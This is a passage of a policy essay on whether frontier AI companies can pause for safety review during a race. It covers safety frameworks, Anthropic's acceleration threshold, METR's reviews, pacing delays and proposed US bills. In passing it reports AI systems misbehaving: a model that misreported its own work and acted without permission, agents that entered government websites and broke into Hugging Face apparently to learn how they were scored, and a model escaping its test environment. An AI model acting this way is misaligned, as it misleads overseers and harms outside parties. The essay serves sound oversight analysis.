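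| Who decides | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, under the 2024 policy | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | More security, monitoring and testing, and public risk reports | Safeguards before release for "High", and during development too for "Critical" | Tighter security, and a written case that the risk is acceptable before release |

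Outside evaluators can advise under all three policies, but none of the policies lets them stop a release.

### How the promises to stop became weaker

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. The only exception was an emergency in which an actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in 2024, saying it might lower its safeguards if another leading developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its contribution to the danger would be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

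In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its policy now separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

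OpenAI's 2023 draft framework would have stopped further development of any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. The 2025 version added a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment, and it promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

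In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind proposed to pause deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In the 2025 version, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might adopt them only if others did.

The companies have a reasonable argument for these clauses. If anyone can already use a rival's unguarded model to plan an attack, guarding a second model protects few people. The formal models of racing also suggest that a careful competitor sometimes does better by rushing when its rival is careless.

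But such a clause requires a company to judge its rival correctly, which the United States failed to do over the German bomb and the missile gap. Under these clauses, one company dropping its safeguards also gives the other two grounds to weaken theirs, even if everyone acts in good faith. Harvard's scientists had no such clause in the insulin race and had to follow the high-containment rule even though Genentech did not.

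### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that accelerates AI research. A company that relies on its models to build their successors might lose track of how the work is done. Zinner explains that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for its models to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI. The second also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up and that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

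The published version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered its models as of July 15, acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

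METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read both versions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private report, but such estimates are far too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. The public report may therefore have been right, but it presented a very close call as much clearer than it was.

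METR had been harsher about the earlier February 2026 report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its work on acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

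Other outside reviews had stricter terms. METR's reviewers had only the internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to the report, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

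That is a plausible reason, since a rival would like to know how Anthropic had sped up its research. But withholding the evidence leaves everyone else dependent on METR's judgment. METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group of experts might have read it differently. Competition restricted public review much more than expert review here, as secrecy did in the nuclear weapons program.

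The review was also slow given how fast its subject was changing. METR published it on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date the risk report covered. If Anthropic's research had doubled in speed, it would have made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it previously made in about 32.

### The declaration of November 10

Anthropic announced its decision on the threshold in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. In the first version, on October 26, Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2 it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it declared the threshold met because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

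A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with uncertainty, not to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. On November 6, Cotra (2026) had gone further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from the study's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

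Letting a forecast trigger the rule makes sense because benchmark scores show a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its November filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterward. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

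The declaration didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Under the policy, the company plans to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behavior by people or other AI systems. It also plans security research, broader alignment tests, and tougher attempts to break its own safeguards. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

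### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. On November 30 he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for its rivals. Three of them were delays:

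| Step | What Anthropic held back | For how long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data | At least six weeks, from November to January | Other research |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable | 14 days after training | Safety and security work |
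| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Internal use |

The three delays are easy to confuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) opens as if the six-week delay applied to a model's release.

The release pause is the clearest example of a review that changed a decision. Anthropic tested the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, found them below the standard its more capable models required, and postponed some launches. Amodei also wrote, as quoted by CyberScoop, that the company had restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

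The training delay had a less specific cause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy the model. He wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision, which he presented as a choice. The passage does not tie the delay to the threshold that Anthropic had declared met three weeks earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore drop them without breaking its policy.

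### Were six weeks a lot?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay would halve that lead.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a very different figure from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the delay, so most of the progress that leads to later models continues.

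Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. Amodei compared the delay with the gap between companies, and a model that starts training six weeks late may well reach customers six weeks late. Lifland estimated when AI would become dangerous. On his figures, Anthropic gave up a noticeable commercial advantage but did very little to slow the technology.

The waiting period might do more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout AI's takeover of AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second isn't an independent check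 on the first. Gould and Bostock say the effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can control, a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. He regards this as hopelessly inadequate, and criticizes Amodei for recommending a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry while adopting a much shorter one at his own company.

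These estimates don't measure whether the delay makes anything safer. Apollo's engineers used their delay to build a better hatch, and the hatch's value didn't depend on how far the Moon landing slipped. If Anthropic uses six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it reduces a real danger even if capabilities arrive only three days later. Parekh reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. Those moves may set the company back more than the delay does.

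It is also unclear how much the delay slowed Anthropic's work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks refining those models anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also given METR and two other organizations access similar to that of employees, so they could notice one too. Investors were not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one morning's price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would do.

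In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the original S-1 that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. A month later it did, but only slightly. This fits two predictions of the formal models: competitors accept small delays more readily than large ones, and they want their rivals to face the same rule before they accept more.

### The model that OpenAI held back

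In a simpler case, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was worse than the previous model in these respects.

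On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would not release the model as planned. Zeff reported that the company was abandoning the launch to work on the safety of later models, while Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. It had recently disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization.

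In this case, reviewers found specific faults in a finished product days or weeks before launch, and the company cancelled the launch even though it had close rivals. In 1986, Morton Thiokol's engineers also identified a specific danger shortly before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, but their managers overruled them.

OpenAI had other reasons to hold back. The agents' behavior had already embarrassed it, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. A model that lies about its work and ignores the limits of its task is also a poor product. So this case offers little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a fault that endangered only outsiders and that customers would never notice. It supports the prediction that competitors are most careful in reviewing accidents that would hurt them.

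OpenAI's formal framework may have had little to do with the decision. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not dishonesty toward users, so OpenAI was probably applying a separate standard for release. Anthropic's training delay was likewise a choice by its leaders. At both companies, managers' willingness to act on bad news seems to have mattered more than the written thresholds.

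### Who could say no

Both companies had active rivals, yet their internal reviewers had enough time and information to find real problems, and their findings stopped or postponed launches. These cases count against the strong claim that racing makes deliberation impossible, at least when the deliberation is about means.

The third question is whether reviewers could change or stop the work. Only the companies' own leaders could, and they were also responsible for the schedule. METR could publish its disagreement but had no vote. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, can request an external review of the August risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one. He reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust anyway.

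Insiders did stop work in this case, which is evidence against the prediction that only reviewers independent of the schedule can do so. Sandia's experience still suggests a reason to want independent reviewers. For fifteen years its engineers had good evidence about unsafe weapons, and their own managers repeatedly chose not to press it. An AI company with different leaders, or a smaller lead over its competitors, could receive the same test results and release the model.

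### Whether to build it at all

Companies use the frameworks to review how they build AI, rather than whether to build it. When a model crosses a threshold, the company has to decide which safeguards to add, and the policy is written on the assumption that work will continue once they are in place. Amodei wrote that when he entered the field, the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

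The people who would have to keep that promise about ends have strong reasons not to reach that conclusion. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has told investors that its main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic also encourages everyone else to race.

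Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's position with an example. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when someone else does, Anthropic makes things worse by stopping alone.

The conclusion depends on how the other companies would react, which Dearnaley's example leaves out. Suppose three companies, including Anthropic, are equally likely to finish first. While all three race, the chance of a good outcome is about 67%. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, it falls to 60%. But if its decision shocks rivals or governments into enough caution to raise the others' chances of a good outcome by more than 7 percentage points, stopping is the better choice. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which suggests that rivals would respond at least somewhat if Anthropic stopped.

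## Do the conditions that protected review in the past hold for AI?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back work because their own leaders chose to. Earlier reviews usually had firmer support than a leader's decision. Most American molecular biologists depended on one funder, weapons engineers had a numerical design target, and an accident on the way to the Moon would have killed NASA's own astronauts. AI developers work under some of these conditions, mostly in weaker forms.

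### A common rule-setter

The NIH could set rules for recombinant DNA because it paid for most of the research. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so no public body has that leverage over them, and a government that wants to bind them has to use the law.

The US government has already held back AI models, in an improvised way. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had forced the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they thought it had similar capabilities. President Trump's June order on AI only invited companies to show their models to security agencies during a 30-day window. It gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*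 (2026). Export law is therefore the stronger tool, but it is meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, and a model can be dangerous without leaving the country.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July made a broader request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Like the Berg letter of 1974, it came from people doing the work themselves. But unlike Berg and his colleagues, who gave up some of their own experiments, the AI employees did not promise to stop any of their work.

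Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that no lab can slow down alone. If this is a prisoner's dilemma, only enforcement would help. But the letter suggests something closer to the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, in which case reliable ways to measure what rivals are doing would help a good deal even without enforcement. One bill that responds to the letter would provide some of that measurement. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to track how far AI systems develop their own successors.

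*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals in Congress that go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
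| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| What a model must pass | Government safety standards | Government approval before release | No binding federal standards |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, if it is dangerous |
| Can it limit the pace of development? | Yes | Not directly | Not directly |

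The biggest difference is in the last row. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could enforce limits on how fast companies' models grow in capability and require a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

They also think 18 months is far too long to wait for most of the SAFE AI Act's measures to start. The NIH took 16 months after Asilomar to issue its full guidelines, but it adopted interim rules the day after the meeting. The act's closest equivalent to those interim rules is an emergency power to halt models, which the Commerce secretary would get almost immediately.

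None of these bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. The Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules. Treasury Secretary Bessent gave one reason in September, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

The NIH's authority also stopped at the border, but the insulin researchers who went abroad found rules nearly as strict as the American ones. A US AI rule with the same limit would be harder to accept, because the US–China talks have not produced a matching Chinese rule. States face the same problem on a smaller scale. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, a concession that their own laws were not enough.

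### Accidents that hurt the company responsible

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Hugging Face was the immediate victim, but the attack also hurt OpenAI. California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

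It is hard to say whether these consequences changed OpenAI's conduct. The training pause and the cancelled launch in September are what we would expect if the incident had made the company more careful. But OpenAI was also dealing with other intrusions by its agents, and GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were reason enough to hold that model back. California sued seven weeks after the second decision, so the lawsuit itself can't have caused either one, though OpenAI's lawyers may have expected it. OpenAI had also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, whereas NASA took 20 months to fly a crew after the Apollo fire.

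The political effects are easier to trace. The Office of Rep. Trahan quotes Congresswoman Houchin, a Republican supporter of the original FRONTIER Act, who cited a model's escape from its developer's test environment that same week. Jacobs made a similar point about models that hack other companies' systems when she announced the SAFE AI Act (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). One of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). This prompted the first action of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which told companies to report such incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility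 will not be tolerated".

The SAFE AI Act would make accidents more expensive for developers by holding them liable when their models do unintended things to outsiders. In the two-month review example, when a rival was due within four months and outsiders bore the accident's cost of 200, skipping review was worth 80 and reviewing was worth 63. Each unit of damage that a court makes the racer pay lowers the value of skipping by 0.2 and the value of reviewing by 0.1. Review therefore becomes the better choice only when the racer expects to pay more than 170 for an accident, or 85% of the damage.

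Liability is hard to enforce through the courts because victims have to find out who harmed them and then win their case. Even then, no company can fully pay for a disaster that costs more than the company owns. Liability is therefore a reasonable remedy for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but a poor one for the catastrophes that most worry the letter's signers.

### A standard that engineers can test

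The Walske criteria set a limit on acceptable risk for weapons engineers, allowing a nuclear explosion in no more than one in a million accidents. AI capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do, and they don't set an acceptable chance of disaster.

Even the abilities are difficult to measure, as METR found when it tried to tell whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for faster research.

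Lawmakers have tried to use computing power, which is easier to count. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act used the same figure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance around the world. But on December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less computing power than the 10²⁶ threshold. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, although he thinks computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

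A law can still apply to Anthropic if the company has trained even one larger model. But a rule applied to each model separately would miss some of the most capable ones, and a cap on computing power would slow progress less than expected.

The alternative is to measure capabilities, which the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would require. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of growth at that rate. A regulator could write a limit in these terms. However, the index measures general ability, not danger, and a company could stay under the limit in public while using a stronger model in private.

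The weapons engineers also had a measurement problem, and they got around it by combining two devices that were unlikely to fail for the same reason. AI companies can also combine safeguards, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a separate filter. But an attacker, unlike a fire, will keep trying different tricks until one gets past both the model and the filter. A failure rate from ordinary testing is therefore a poor guide to how the safeguards would perform against a determined attacker.

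### How long a lead lasts

Amodei estimated that American companies were at most a few months apart and 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He was defending a six-week delay, which looked more generous if rivals were close. But Epoch's results also suggest a close race at the top. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and eight days later Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Public releases are an imperfect guide, since the companies also have stronger unreleased models.

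Suppose that the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of China. If it stopped work during a review while everyone else continued, it would lose these shares of its lead:

| Review | Length | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary window in the June order | 30 days | 33% | 11% |
| Wait that Amodei proposes for the industry | 60 to 90 days | 66% to 99% | 22% to 33% |
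| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 85% | 28% |
| NIH certification of pBR322 in 1977 | Almost 6 months | 188% | 62% |

These are upper limits. Anthropic kept working during METR's study, so the study did not reduce the company's lead. Amodei's proposed wait would only keep a much stronger model from helping to build the next one, and researchers could use older models in the meantime.

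The table also shows why a common rule matters. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead. If all the American companies waited, none would fall behind another, and the country would lose at most a third of its nine-month lead over China. But three such waits would use up that lead unless American companies made up ground in between or China adopted a similar rule.

When AI progress speeds up, more of it happens during each of these reviews. METR found that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. At that pace, a 30-day review spans as much progress as 60 days used to.

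There may be more time than this suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital or a court has to change how it works before a better model makes much difference to it. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. METR's finding is compatible with this, since it covers only well-specified tasks.

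Their argument is convincing for harms that spread as people adopt AI, such as lost jobs or bad medical advice, because reviewers can watch the first users and still act in time. It is less reassuring about harms that don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was involved and no institution had to adapt first. Reviewers have to keep up with the models' development to catch dangers like that.

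### Reviewers outside the schedule

So far, outside evaluators such as METR can only advise AI companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they accepted deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, when each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

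The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also choose their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Drell panel similarly complained that the armed service using a nuclear weapon always chaired the group reviewing its safety.

Still, companies can keep voluntary promises when they fear being regulated by law. The threat of a law helped keep biotechnology companies within the NIH guidelines, and the three AI bills may help keep AI companies to the accord as long as the bills seem likely to pass.

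The bills would give reviewers more power. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff wrote that one of the most promising ideas was to place truly independent monitors inside AI companies. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work there and test models before the companies used them internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use is important because a company can use a new model for research long before any customer sees it. Such testing would not have been enough to prevent the July break-in, which happened during an evaluation, so the evaluators would also have to make sure their own tests were secure.

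The Commerce secretary, who could block a release under the SAFE AI Act, has no stake in any one company's launch date. But the secretary serves a president who wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and so could still feel pressure not to delay a release. Rivalry with the Soviet Union put similar pressure on the officials who kept the SRAM-A missile on alert.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

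In November Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also impose the wait of 60 to 90 days and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*, meaning that an industry was shaping its regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and a rule that slows every company down helps those already near the lead.

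The best reply is that the burden can fall mainly on large or leading companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required annual audits only of developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, which excludes nearly every start-up. Amodei's wait would apply when a company had a much stronger model than before, so it would often delay the leader first and give others a chance to catch up. A company trying to protect its position would be unlikely to choose that rule unless it expected to fall behind.

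Another version of the charge has better evidence. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are today. According to The Next Web, the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said that a passage that would have overridden some state laws was "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite it.

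Sacks fears rules strict enough to keep competitors out, which Congress could address by exempting small companies. Hashim fears that the rules will be too weak to constrain the incumbents, and Congress could respond by not letting the industry write the text. The SAFE AI Act gives the government considerably more power than Anthropic's draft did, so its sponsors, at least, have not simply adopted the company's version. The industry could still capture the new regulator later if it had to recruit most of its experts from the companies it oversees.

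### Could AI speed up review?

If AI is speeding up development, it might speed up review too, and some evidence suggests it can help. In August, AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable failures in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, reports that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

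AI has been much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE*, also from August, by asking models to pick the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it. AI can therefore already speed up the parts of a review that have a clear measure of success, but people still have to decide what to look for and whether the answer is good enough.

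Those decisions limit how much time AI can save. Suppose a 90-day review consists of 60 days of testing and 30 days of human judgment. If AI made the testing ten times faster, the review would take 36 days, and even instant testing would leave 30. If models also improved twice as fast, those 36 days would cover as much progress as 72 days did before, only a fifth less than during the original review.

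They would also have to trust the AI that did the testing. If it came from the same company as the model under review, or had been trained on similar data, the two might share a fault that the testing would not reveal.
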